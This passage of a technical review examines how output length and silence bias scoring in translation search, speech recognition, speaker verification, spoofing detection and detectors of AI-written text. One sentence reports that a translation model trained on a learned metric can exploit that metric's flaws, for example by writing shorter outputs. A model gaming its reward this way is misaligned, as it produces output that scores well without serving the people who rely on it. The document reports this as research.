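Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used exact search instead of beam search to find the model's highest-scoring translation. Each new token can only lower the score, so the search can abandon any partial translation that scores below the best finished one, though it is still too slow for everyday use. On 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German, the empty translation scored highest 51.8% of the time, and almost always for sentences of more than 40 tokens. Exact search reached 2.1 BLEU, compared with 30.3 for a beam of 10. Beam search missed the highest-scoring output for 57.7% of the sentences,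 and those misses kept its translations usable. With a larger and better model, the empty translation still scored highest for 25.8% of sentences.

Banning empty outputs didn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required outputs to be at least a quarter of the source length, many were still less than half as long as the source. But when they fixed the length at that of the beam-search output, exact search and beam search had the same BLEU, 37.0 on the sentences they could process. The model's scores therefore ranked outputs of equal length reasonably well and failed mainly when used to compare outputs of different lengths. Yoshida and colleagues found the same for short outputs: the highest-scoring translation of a given length, up to 12 tokens, was almost always fluent if the length allowed a complete sentence.

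### The corrections in one example

Suppose a search finds three candidate translations. The first stops after 2 tokens and has a log-likelihood of −3. The second is a good translation of 10 tokens and has a log-likelihood of −6. The third repeats the same phrase until it reaches 30 tokens and has a log-likelihood of −9. The table shows their scores under six rules, where s is the log-likelihood, n is the number of tokens, and L is the expected length of the translation, here 10.

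| Rule | Formula | 2 tokens | 10 tokens | 30 tokens | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | s | −3 | −6 | −9 | 2 tokens |
| Mean | s/n | −1.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 30 tokens |
| Google's length penalty, α = 0.6 | s / ((5 + n)/6)^α | −2.7 | −3.5 | −3.1 | 2 tokens |
| Word reward, γ = 0.3 | s + γn | −2.4 | −3.0 | 0 | 30 tokens |
| Bounded reward, r = 0.5 | s + r·min(n, L) | −2.0 | −1.0 | −4.0 | 10 tokens |
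| BP-Norm | s/n + min(1 − L/n, 0) | −5.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 30 tokens |

The sum picks the truncated output and the mean picks the repetitive one, whose later tokens are easy to predict. Google's penalty is a compromise between the two. It leaves the sum unchanged at α = 0 and helps long outputs more as α increases. But no value of α selects the good translation here, because the choice jumps straight from the 2-token output to the 30-token one at an α of about 0.68. The word reward fails in the same way, with a jump at a γ of about 0.21. Tuning a single parameter can therefore fail to select the right output at any setting.

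The bounded reward works because it adds nothing for tokens beyond the expected length. Any r above 0.375 selects the 10-token output. BP-Norm adds BLEU's penalty for short outputs to the mean, but it does not prevent outputs that are too long. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues combined it with a stopping rule that treats L as the maximum length.

### What each correction gained

Dividing by length became popular in translation because it has no parameter to tune. Speech recognizers that search for a transcript also use it. In *Six Challenges*, dividing by length improved the best result for five of eight language pairs. It raised Murray and Chiang's Russian–English system from 24.9 to 26.2 BLEU with a beam of 10, and from 3.7 to 25.3 with a beam of 1,000. Their English–French system, whose outputs were already slightly longer than the references, lost 0.4 points with a beam of 10.

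Stahlberg and Byrne found that dividing scores by length raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU on the sentences they could process. Beam search with a beam of 10 and no length correction still did better, at 37.0. The correction fixed the problem with translation length but did not make the score a fully reliable measure of quality.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that a gentler length penalty worked better than simply dividing a translation's log-probability by its length. On English–French development data, the length penalty alone raised BLEU from 30.3 to at most 31.2, at α = 0.8. A separate penalty for source words apparently left untranslated raised it to 31.4 without any length penalty. Using both penalties at full strength reduced it to 27.2. After the model was further trained with reinforcement learning, the two together added only 0.2 points. Much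 of the length penalty's benefit evidently came from compensating for the lack of a check that the translation was complete.

A word reward needs more careful tuning. Murray and Chiang's method increases γ, the reward per word, when the outputs are shorter than the references and decreases it when they are longer. With a beam of 10, the tuned γ was 1.20 for French–English but 0.35 for English–French, although the two systems had the same design and training data. For Russian–English, it fell from 0.72 to 0.56 as the beam grew from 10 to 1,000. Tuning took between 7 minutes and 18 hours. The word reward scored 26.5 BLEU on Russian–English and 30.3 on German–English, close to the 26.2 and 30.7 from plain division by length.

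Yang and colleagues compared more rules on a single Chinese–English system. With beams of about 40, the mean scored 34.3 BLEU on the test set, and its outputs were only 88% as long as the references. A bounded reward with L set to a fixed multiple of the source length scored 36.0. Predicting L for each sentence with a small neural network raised this to 36.1, so most of the benefit came from having a bound. These two rules required tuning the reward r, to 1.3 and 1.4 respectively. An adaptive version sets the reward at each step to the average surprisal of the tokens in the beam. This version and BP-Norm both scored 36.2 without a reward to tune, though they still depend on the length predictor.

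The paper reports a gain of 2.0 points over the mean, but nearly half of that came from a better rule for when to stop searching. With that rule, the mean scored 35.1. Anyone comparing length corrections should therefore keep the rest of the procedure the same.

### A length penalty from training

Some of the bias came from label smoothing, a common training technique that discourages overconfidence. The model normally learns to give the correct token a probability of 1. Label smoothing takes a share α of that probability, usually 0.1, and spreads it evenly over the whole vocabulary. Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, worked out the effect on sequence scores. If q is the true probability of a token and V the size of the vocabulary, a model that has learned its targets perfectly predicts

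(1 − α)q + α/V.

For likely tokens, the second term is negligible, so the logarithm is about log q + log(1 − α). With α at 0.1, the log(1 − α) term lowers the summed log score by 0.105 per token, or about 1 for a 10-token output and 4 for a 40-token one.

The end token always keeps a probability of at least α/V, so with a vocabulary of 32,000, the empty translation can't score below −12.7. An output of 121 or more tokens loses at least that much to smoothing, even if every token is certain, so the empty translation always scores higher.

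To undo the smoothing, Liang and colleagues subtracted a small amount δ from every predicted probability, set negative results to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to one. With a beam of 200, this improved English–Chinese translation from 23.7 to 26.5 BLEU. But the theoretical value of δ, α/V, produced only 0.3 points of the 2.8-point gain. The rest required a δ 1,000 times as large, which must have been correcting something other than smoothing.

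Label smoothing was only a partial cause of the losses at larger beam sizes, since models without it also lost points. When the beam grew from 4 to 200, English–Chinese translation lost 5.8 points with smoothing and 3.8 without. English–French lost 3.5 with it and 3.4 without.

When a detector uses log-probabilities from a model trained with label smoothing, the same per-token penalty makes their sum fall further as length increases but shifts their mean by a roughly constant amount.

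### Current systems and their metrics

Large language models have made the wide-beam problem less relevant. *Salute the Classic* (2024), which fine-tuned Llama 2 models to translate German into English, concluded that the problem may not apply to them. The most probable output of a large language model can still be bad. Yoshida and colleagues found that it was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts given to the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. But current systems seldom search for the most probable output. For example, Kocmi and colleagues entered the 2026 WMT translation competition without any special search method, after training their model on preferences between translations and with rewards from a language model judge.

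Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, select among complete translations instead of partial ones. Their system produces a translation, then tries seven times to improve on its latest version. A judge model compares every pair of the eight versions in both orders, and the version with the most wins becomes the output. They prompt the judge to ignore length, but it may not do so.

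Length effects can also come from quality estimation, in which a metric rates a translation against its source, without a reference. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes using one such metric as a training reward, MetricX-24 QE, which predicts an error score from 0 (best) to 25. A model trained on such a reward can learn to exploit its flaws, and *Mending the Holes* (2026) collects cases in which MetricX allowed this. If the metric penalizes length, the model may learn to write shorter translations.

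*Penalizing Length* (2025) tested for this in three learned metrics and several language model judges, using ten languages paired with English. One experiment joined consecutive segments of a document into longer and longer passages. Longer passages can contain more errors, but the predicted errors also grew in passages that contained none. In a related check, MetricX-24 QE rated the first five segments together worse than the first segment alone in 80% of 472 documents.

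Another experiment compared a shorter and a longer translation of the same text. Two professional annotators had independently judged the translations in each of 1,759 pairs equally good, so an unbiased metric should score the shorter one higher half the time. The learned metrics scored it higher in 53% to 55% of pairs, a small bias but larger than chance would explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, scoring each translation separately, scored the shorter one higher in only 41.5% of pairs. Two smaller judge models were close to 50%, but they returned usable scores for only about half of the pairs. Replacing a learned metric with a judge model can therefore reverse the direction of the bias.

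The paper traces MetricX's growing error predictions to its training data, which contained few long translations without errors. Larger versions of the metric were no less biased, but this evidence is indirect because it comes from the paired translations, not the joined passages.

The paper tested a remedy: train the metric to predict error density, which is the error score divided by length, then multiply the prediction by length. A correct text with a predicted density of zero then has an error score of zero at any length. The correction reduced the bias in passages of more than three segments. Agreement with human ratings hardly changed for single sentences but fell slightly, by 1.2 to 1.4 points, for the longest passages, where the correction was most needed. Giving the metric a reference translation also reduced the bias without removing it.

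### What carries over to detection

Dividing by length can overcorrect in a detector as it does in translation, and per-token averages of uncertainty scores have the same weakness. Fitted corrections are also specific to the system that produced them. If γ can differ threefold between two directions of the same language pair, a detector's correction is unlikely to work after a change of model or type of text. The joined passages suggest a direct test, which is to join texts known to lack what the detector is meant to detect and see whether the score rises. Designers who train a detector on totals, such as the number of suspicious statements in a document, could instead train it on the rate per token.

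Other parts of the translation work depend on comparing outputs for one input. A difficult source sentence lowers the scores of all its candidates, so their ranking stays largely the same. A detector compares unrelated texts with one threshold, so a difference in difficulty can determine which texts it flags. Suppose news articles average a score of −3 per token under some model and legal contracts average −4. A detector that flags any text with a mean above −3.5 will flag typical news and pass typical contracts, whoever wrote them, and correcting for length will not change that.

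A search also only needs to rank the best candidate first, whereas a detector has to keep its false-positive rate steady across lengths. A reward of 3 per token would centre the summed scores of news articles on zero at every length, but the scores would still spread out as articles get longer, so a larger share of long articles than short ones would exceed any threshold above zero.

The source sentence tells a translation system roughly how long the output should be. The bounded reward and BP-Norm rely on this, and Murray and Chiang tuned their word reward only to match the length of the references. An essay or a conversation has no correct length, so the designer of a detector has to tune the correction on known negative texts until the false-positive rate is about the same for short and long texts.

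## Correcting for duration and silence in speech systems

A recording's duration roughly limits how many words it can contain, which gives a speech system a guide to the right output length that a text detector lacks. But part of the recording may be silence. Duration and silence affect speech recognizers, which choose among transcripts, differently from systems that verify speakers or detect synthetic voices.

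### Missing words and endless repetition

Many speech recognizers generate a transcript one token at a time and rank candidates by log-likelihood, as neural translation systems do. In both kinds of system, summing the token log-probabilities favours outputs that stop early, and dividing the sum by length can favour outputs that repeat themselves. Engineers count missing words as deletions and extra words as insertions. The word error rate is the number of deletions, insertions and wrong words divided by the number of words spoken, so it can exceed 100% when there are many insertions.

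The survey *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) explains that two candidates with the same number of tokens may cover different amounts of the audio. A candidate can skip half the recording or transcribe the same second twice, and its score may still look normal. Recognizers therefore usually set a minimum and a maximum number of tokens in proportion to the number of frames. Suitable limits depend on the script and how the system splits words into tokens.

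Zhou, Schlüter and Ney (2020), in *Robust Beam Search for Encoder-Decoder Attention Based Speech Recognition without Length Bias*, measured both failures on audiobook recordings whose sentences averaged 17.8 words. They compared the plain sum, their own method and a common correction, which divides by length and lets a transcript end only when the end token scores well enough against the best alternative.

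| Rule | Beam size | Deletions | Insertions | Average length in words | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 64 | 1,300 | 600 | 17.5 | 11.1% |
| Sum | 5,000 | 13,500 | 300 | 13.2 | 32.0% |
| Division by length, with end rule | 64 | 200 | 600 | 17.9 | 7.5% |
| Division by length, with end rule | 5,000 | 200 | 4,600 | 19.3 | 15.7% |
| Explicit length model | 64 | 200 | 500 | 17.8 | 7.2% |
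| Explicit length model | 5,000 | 300 | 500 | 17.8 | 7.2% |

With the wide beam, the common correction replaced deletions with insertions. In one recording the speaker says "Glorious London", and the correct transcript has a log-likelihood of −10.55, or a mean of −3.52 per token. The wide-beam search also found a transcript that repeats "de l'oiseau" four times, with a log-likelihood of −111.39. Its mean over about 34 tokens is −3.28, so the corrected score ranks it above the correct transcript.

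The explicit length model uses only probabilities that the recognizer already computes. At each step, the program adds up the probability of all the candidates in the beam and works out what share of it belongs to candidates that end there. A candidate that ends at step N then scores

(its share of the beam's probability at step N) × (the product, over all earlier steps, of the share that did not end).

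Suppose a truncated transcript ends at step 2 with a probability of 0.001, when the beam's total is 0.1. Its share is 1%, so it scores 0.01. The full transcript ends at step 10 with a probability of 0.0004, but by then the beam's total is 0.0005, so its share is 80%. If no other candidate has ended in between, the full transcript scores 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.79, and ranks above the truncated one, which the sum would have picked.

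The method depends on the beam discarding unlikely candidates. If the beam kept every candidate, it would hold a total probability of 0.999 at step 10, which is everything except the 0.001 that ended at step 2. The full transcript would then score (0.0004 / 0.999) × 0.999, which is its original probability of 0.0004, and the truncated one would score higher, at 0.001. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but a beam of 5,000 was still narrow enough for the correction to work.

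Repetition gets worse when the audio differs from the training data. In *Attentional Speech Recognition Models Misbehave on Out-of-Domain Utterances*, Keung, Niu and colleagues (2020) trained a recognizer on audiobooks and tested it on 39,323 recordings of British conversations from the early 1990s, each no longer than 15 seconds. It produced transcripts of at least 200 characters for 170 of them, mostly the same words repeated. The recognizer used Google's length penalty from translation at full strength, α = 1. Reducing α to 0.8 left 66 of the 170 long transcripts, 0.6 left 26, and 0 left 11, but the word error rate on audiobooks rose from 4.7% to 6.7%.

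These counts cover only the 170 recordings that failed at α = 1, so they omit any that failed only at a lower α. The 11 that still failed without any length penalty must have another cause. In one failed example, the model's attention, which selects the part of the audio to transcribe next, kept returning to the same stretch. An older type of recognizer that moves through the audio frame by frame produced no such transcripts.

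Keung and colleagues then trained a model to predict the number of tokens from the audio, and cut off any transcript at 1.3 times the prediction. This left 10 of the 170 long transcripts and kept the word error rate on audiobooks at 4.7%. Cutting at exactly the predicted length raised the error rate to 11.4%, because the prediction was off by 2.7 tokens on average. Truncation doesn't recover the words that a loop replaced, so a system that needs a correct transcript should also flag the recording.

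### Whisper's rejection rules

Whisper, an open speech recognizer from OpenAI, processes audio in 30-second segments and checks each transcript before accepting it. If the average log-probability per token is below −1.0, Whisper tries again at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. It also tries again if the ratio of the text's length to its compressed length is high, because repetitive text compresses well. Whisper separately estimates the probability that a segment contains no speech, and discards the text if this probability exceeds 0.6 and the average log-probability is low.

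The compression check catches repetition that the average log-probability can miss. Repeated phrases are easy to predict, so a long loop can have an excellent average. But a short invented phrase such as "thanks for watching" can pass both checks, because it is fluent and contains too little repetition to compress well. If its average is high, it also overrides the no-speech estimate.

Tests on audio without speech suggest that much invented text gets past Whisper's default cut-offs for average log-probability and no-speech probability. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) uses these cut-offs to define invented text. By this definition, the small version of Whisper invented text for 72.6% of test clips and large-v3 for 86.8%. The large-v3 rate ranged from 73.6% to 95.2% across sound collections.

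*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) found a lower rate in a much larger test. Large-v3 produced words for 40.3% of 301,317 files that contained noise, natural sounds or silence. Only 9.1% of these outputs contained loops, so a perfect check for repetition would have missed most of them. About 35% were "thank you" or "thanks for watching". The test fixed the temperature at zero, so it doesn't show how much the repeated attempts would have helped.

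The failure rate fell and then rose as duration increased. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 sounds to set durations, Whisper produced text for 52.1% of them at 1 second, 11.6% at 10 seconds, 27.4% at 20 seconds and 62.3% at 30 seconds. A test at a single duration could therefore miss most of the failures, and a correction that assumes a steady trend would be wrong for either the shortest or the longest sounds.

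Detecting speech before transcription helped much more than adjusting Whisper's settings. Barański and colleagues added stretches of noise to recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. Where the noise did not overlap the speech, the word error rate was 104.8%. Removing the non-speech parts with a detector called Silero reduced it to 8.0%. Deleting loops and a list of commonly invented phrases from the transcripts reduced it to 17.1%, and using both methods reduced it to 6.5%. The deletion method also reduced detected inventions to zero, but the test counted only the loops and listed phrases that the method deletes.

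Length also affects the phrase list. To keep common expressions off the list, Barański and colleagues required a log-probability below −10 from a separate language model. This is a sum over tokens, so long phrases can qualify even if they are ordinary. "Thank you" scores −9.22 and stays off the list, but "I'm not sure what I'm doing here" scores −28.97 and occurred often enough to qualify. The filter would therefore delete that sentence even when somebody really said it.

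Training a recognizer to stay silent can also suppress real speech. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested five versions of Whisper without repeated attempts. Large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room noise and 97.0% of 600 clips of music. A version trained partly on non-speech audio did so for 16.7% and 31.0%. But it correctly transcribed 41.1% of phrases that speakers actually said, compared with 69.8% for large-v3, and it returned nothing for 58.0% of clips containing repeated speech.

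Zolkepli got better results by also training on recordings in which synthetic voices say the commonly invented phrases. The best of these models wrote words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and correctly transcribed 82.7% of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8% of clips in a separate set of real recordings without voices. Filters also need to be tested on both audio without speech and real speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), for example, reports both the text that survives the no-speech filter and the share of real speech that the filter rejects.

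Operators should also check that the rules are running. According to Zolkepli, vLLM, a program that many companies use to run models, offers none of Whisper's three cut-offs. Zolkepli also cites a study by Koenecke and colleagues (2024) of more than 13,000 clips, in which Whisper invented text more often for speakers with longer pauses, a symptom of the language disorder aphasia.

### Why one verification threshold fails

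A speaker verification system decides whether two recordings come from the same person, for example when a customer phones a bank. A neural network turns each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice, and the system scores how similar the two embeddings are. A short recording contains fewer speech sounds, so its embedding is less reliable, and two recordings of the same person tend to get a lower score when one of them is short. A threshold that suits one-minute recordings may therefore reject many genuine callers who speak for five seconds.

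Ferrer, McLaren and Brümmer (2021), in *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions*, warn that a system can separate speakers well under each set of conditions and still make decisions worse than chance if its threshold comes from other conditions. The usual remedy is calibration, which converts the raw score into a log-likelihood ratio. This is the logarithm of how many times more probable the recordings are if one person made both than if two people did. The threshold then follows from the costs of the two errors and the prior odds that the speaker is genuine:

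threshold = log(cost of accepting an impostor / cost of rejecting the right person) − log(prior odds).

If accepting an impostor is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine caller, and half of all callers are genuine, the threshold is log 10, or 2.3. The same threshold works for short and long recordings if the calibration is right for both.

Ordinary calibration multiplies every raw score by one weight and adds a constant. Thienpondt, Desplanques and Demuynck (2020) point out in *The IDLab VoxSRC-20 Submission* that this keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't improve the equal error rate. That is the error rate at the threshold where the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates are equal. Adding duration to the calibration can change the order, because two pairs of recordings with the same raw score may receive different calibrated scores. In their test on unfamiliar data, adding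 duration reduced the equal error rate from 2.89% to 2.68%.

### From a fixed function to a fitted model

The simplest correction adds a fixed function of duration to the score. Khosravani, Glackin and colleagues (2016), in *The Intelligent Voice 2016 Speaker Recognition System*, found that the best threshold shifted with the duration of the test recording, and corrected for this with

−0.2√t,

where t is the duration in seconds. The correction is −0.6 at 9 seconds and −1.55 at 60 seconds, so a long recording needs a higher raw score to pass. Their combined system had an equal error rate of 16.0% with the correction and 17.0% without it. The constant 0.2 depends on the scale of that system's scores, so another system can't simply reuse it.

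In *Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic regression with seven inputs: the raw score and, for each of the two recordings, the logarithm of its duration, the magnitude of its embedding and its signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how loud the speech is compared with the background. The model adds a constant to a weighted sum of the inputs and converts the total, x, into a number between 0 and 1 using 1/(1 + e^−x).

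Li and colleagues don't publish the weights, so the table uses invented ones. It compares two test recordings, of 4 and 60 seconds, with the same 30-second enrolment recording, the voice sample the system has on file. Both test recordings have a raw score of 0.40, and the example assumes they also have the same embedding sizes and noise levels, to isolate duration.

| Input | Weight | Contribution, 4-second test | Contribution, 60-second test |
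|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, 0.40 | 15 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Log of enrolment duration, 30 s | −0.5 | −1.70 | −1.70 |
| Log of test duration | −0.5 | −0.69 | −2.05 |
| Embedding sizes, 20 and 20 | 0.02 each | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Rescaled signal-to-noise ratios, 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.5 each | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Constant | | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| Total | | 0.96 | −0.40 |
| Calibrated score | | 0.72 | 0.40 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system accepts the 4-second recording and rejects the 60-second one. This is equivalent to a raw threshold of 0.34 for the first and 0.43 for the second. A raw score of 0.40 is fairly high for 4 seconds of the same person's speech but low for 60 seconds.

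The calibration in Li and colleagues' system reduced the equal error rate from 2.96% to 2.46% for languages in the official training data and from 5.02% to 4.45% for 38 others. They added all the inputs at once, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from duration.

Adding a duration term shifts all scores at a given duration by the same amount. But a short recording should also produce less confident decisions in both directions, so its log-likelihood ratios need to be closer to zero. Ferrer and colleagues therefore let both the weight on the raw score and the constant depend on the durations of the two recordings. They tried a smooth function of log duration, separate values for each range of durations, and a mixture of the two. Separate values can fit any pattern, but this requires many ranges, which makes it easier to overfit the training data.

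The duration that matters is usually that of the speech, not the whole file. Khosravani and colleagues expected at least 60 seconds of speech in each enrolment recording but found as little as 26 seconds in some. Their neural speech detector misclassified 5.9% of frames, compared with at least 20% for a detector based on loudness, and such errors affect the calibration. On the data used by Thienpondt and colleagues, counting only speech made almost no difference, probably because the share of silence varied little between recordings.

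### Silence as a shortcut in spoofing data

Synthetic speech detectors try to recognize voices that a computer generated or altered. Researchers often train and test them on ASVspoof 2019, a public collection of genuine and fake recordings. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* that the genuine recordings have much longer silences at the beginning and end than the fake ones. Developers of text-to-speech systems usually trim silence from their training data, so the systems produce little of it.

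Müller and colleagues trained a small neural network to detect synthetic speech using only the duration of each recording's opening silence. Its equal error rate was 15.1% on the evaluation data, where guessing would give 50%. On the development data, the rate was 31.1%, because fewer of the synthesis methods there produce silences that differ so obviously in length from those in real speech.

The error rates of full detectors rose sharply when Müller and colleagues trimmed the silence from recordings. Three neural networks had equal error rates of 5.9%, 7.5% and 8.3% with the silence left in. When it was trimmed from both the training and the test data, their rates were between 26% and 28%, higher than the rate from using only the duration of silence in the original recordings. The rate for RawNet2, an official baseline of the 2021 competition, rose from 3.6% to 15.5%. Müller and colleagues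 call this a factor of five, but it is 4.3. The rate for one network trained with silence rose from 7.4% to 35.3% when only the test recordings were trimmed.

These increases may overstate the effect of duration, because trimming also removes the faint background noise and microphone traces in real silence. A synthesizer may not reproduce these well, so a detector could legitimately use them.

### What trimming does to layer rankings

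The same shortcut can mislead researchers who study how a detector works. Large speech models process audio through a series of layers, and researchers train a small classifier on each layer to find which is most useful for detecting fakes. If some layers represent silence better than others, the ranking of layers partly measures how well they represent silence.

In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) tested this on the 12 layers of WavLM Base, a general speech model they left unchanged. They trained classifiers on ASVspoof recordings with or without the opening and closing silence, five times for each setting, and tested each classifier on both versions. Trimming removed sound at either end more than 40 decibels quieter than the loudest part. They also tested the classifiers on In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake recordings of public figures. The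 table shows equal error rates for classifiers that used the mean and standard deviation of layer 4's values over time.

| Training recordings | ASVspoof, untrimmed | ASVspoof, trimmed | In-the-Wild, untrimmed | In-the-Wild, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed | 1.5% | 7.8% | 18.3% | 17.6% |
| Trimmed | 5.4% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 15.1% |

On ASVspoof, trimming silence from the test recordings raised the error rate by 6.3 percentage points for the classifier trained with silence but by only 0.6 for the one trained without it. Among classifiers trained with silence, the increase ranged from 6.3 points at layer 4 to 19.9 at layer 1, so all of them depended on silence to some degree. However, the best layer still had an error rate of 5.0% when all recordings were trimmed, so much of the ability to detect spoofed speech did not depend on silence.

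The ranking of layers changed too. Of the 66 pairs of layers, 52 kept the same order with and without silence (Kendall's τ was 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). Layer 1 fell from sixth place to last, as its error rate rose from 3.2% to 16.0%, but layer 5 remained the best. With a stricter cut-off of 15 decibels, layer 6 took first place. Some of that change may come from losing quiet speech, since this cut-off removed a median of 54% of each genuine recording.

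Many programs add zeros to short recordings to make all recordings equally long, and this padding can affect the result. In WavLM Base, the zeros change how an early stage scales the whole recording. In a random sample of untrimmed recordings, this changed the values at layer 4 by 31% on average. The change was still 15% when the model was set to ignore the padding, so Elabid and Arar processed each recording at its own length.

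### Evidence and artifact

Duration and silence need different treatment because they relate to the label in different ways. In speaker verification, a short recording contains less evidence about the speaker in any language and on any phone line, so calibration should account for duration. In ASVspoof, the link between silence and the label comes from how people made the recordings. The link is reversed in the In-the-Wild dataset, where the median opening silence is 0.24 seconds for fake recordings and zero for genuine ones. Elabid and Arar trained a classifier on silence in ASVspoof and tested it on In-the-Wild, where its equal error rate was between 49% and 58%, no better than guessing.

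Müller and colleagues recommend giving genuine and fake recordings similar durations of silence. This removes duration of silence as a shortcut but keeps the background noise, which may be real evidence. They tried entering silence as a separate input and found no improvement, presumably because the networks could already measure it from the audio. A separate input also would not stop a forger from adding silence to a fake recording.

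Trimming is easier when the recordings already exist, but it can leave part of the shortcut in place. A click or breath before a pause can stop the trimming early, so the pause remains. After trimming at 40 decibels, Elabid and Arar measured the remaining silence with stricter cut-offs and trained another classifier on it alone. Its equal error rate on ASVspoof was 33% to 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

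## Setting thresholds for AI-written text of different lengths

Detectors of AI-written text, like speaker verification systems, have less evidence when the input is short. Their false positives can lead to accusations of cheating. Most published tests use passages of several hundred tokens, but a user may submit a single comment or a two-sentence answer.

### How the detectors form their scores

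The simplest detector scores a passage by its mean log-probability per token. Papers on text detection call this score the log-likelihood, although it is a mean, not a sum. Predictable prose gets a high mean, which the detector treats as a sign of AI text. Log-rank replaces each token's probability with its rank among the model's predictions, so the model's third choice has rank 3. The detector averages the logarithms of these ranks and treats a low average as a sign of AI text.

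Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both adjust for how predictable the subject is. Fast-DetectGPT takes the passage's log-likelihood, subtracts the average expected if each token were drawn from the model's own predictions, and divides the difference by the standard deviation across such draws. Binoculars divides the passage's average surprisal under one model by the average surprisal of one model's predictions under another, and a low ratio suggests AI text. An obscure topic affects both parts of each comparison, so some of its effect cancels.

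A green-list watermark works only if the operator of the generating model adds it. The model favours a secret set of "green" tokens that changes at every step, and the detector counts the green tokens in a text.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

Suppose an operator collects human passages of 200 tokens and sets a threshold that 1% of them exceed. If the scores are normally distributed, this threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the human average. The mean score of a 50-token passage has twice the standard deviation, so at that length the same threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and 12.2% of human passages exceed it.

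Janga and Zhan give the general rule for scores that average over tokens. If a threshold has a false-positive rate of α at length n₀, its rate at length n is

1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x standard deviations, and z is the point with a share α above it. For the 1% threshold set at 200 tokens, the rate is 5.0% at 100 tokens and 30.1% at 10. At 400 tokens it is only 0.05%, so the threshold is stricter than the operator intended. Correlation between neighbouring tokens makes no difference, because it widens the spread by the same factor at both lengths.

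This rule assumes that human text has the same average score at every length. If the average changes, the expression inside Φ gains a second term:

√(ρn) × (μ(n₀) − μ(n))/σ.

Here μ(n) is the average token score of human passages with n tokens, σ is the standard deviation of a token score, and ρ is the effective-sample-size ratio, which accounts for correlation between tokens. If short human passages have a lower average token score than long ones, the term is positive and can reduce the false-positive rate below its intended value.

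### How much text a detector needs

Resetting the threshold for short texts can restore the false-positive rate but not the recall. The threshold has to be far enough above the human average to limit false positives and far enough below the AI average to catch most AI texts. Both distances shrink in proportion to 1/√n, while the gap between the two averages stays the same. The gap is therefore wide enough when

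n ≥ (1/ρ) × ((z₁σ₀ + z₂σ₁)/(μ₁ − μ₀))².

Token scores have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ in human text, and mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ in AI text. The false-positive rate determines z₁, and the recall determines z₂.

In a simulation by Janga and Zhan, token scores had a standard deviation of 1 and averaged 0 for human text and 0.25 for AI text. For a false-positive rate of 1% and a recall of 80%, z₁ is 2.33 and z₂ is 0.84, so the required length before accounting for correlation is ((2.33 + 0.84) / 0.25)², or about 161 tokens. Correlation between tokens made ρ equal to 0.54, which raises the requirement to 298 tokens. The shortest tested length at which the simulated detector reached 80% recall was 300 tokens.

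Accepting a false-positive rate of 5% would reduce the requirement to about 184 tokens. Halving the gap between the averages would instead quadruple the original requirement to nearly 1,200 tokens, so the quality of the score matters more than a moderate change in the false-positive rate.

Recall can be misleading without the false-positive rate. In the simulation, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate at 200 tokens caught 52.5% of 10-token AI texts, but it also flagged 29.5% of human texts of that length. Resetting the threshold for a 1% rate at 10 tokens reduced recall to 4.3%.

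### One threshold on real text

Janga and Zhan then tested log-likelihood, log-rank and Binoculars on human passages from Wikipedia, AG News and Amazon reviews, and on passages that Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B wrote about the same topics. They cut each passage to its first 10, 20, 30, 50, 100 or 200 tokens and aimed for a false-positive rate of 5%.

The table gives results for two of the detectors. The false-positive columns compare a threshold set on 200-token passages with one set on all passages of 10 to 100 tokens together. The recall columns use a separate threshold for each length.

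| Tokens | Log-likelihood: false positives, 200-token threshold | Log-likelihood: false positives, pooled threshold | Log-likelihood: recall | Binoculars: false positives, 200-token threshold | Binoculars: false positives, pooled threshold | Binoculars: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 3.7% | 29.4% | 10.6% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 5.1% | 24.0% | 5.6% | 13.0% |
| 50 | 3.5% | 6.6% | 9.7% | 16.7% | 2.0% | 21.6% |
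| 100 | 3.4% | 8.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% | 1.4% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 5.8% | – | 36.3% | 6.8% | – | 59.1% |

The 200-token threshold flags too many short human texts with Binoculars and too few with log-likelihood. The average Binoculars score of human text is about 0.90 at every length, but scores vary more at short lengths, so more human passages cross the threshold. The average may be stable because missing context makes the opening tokens harder for both models to predict, which would raise both the numerator and the denominator of the score.

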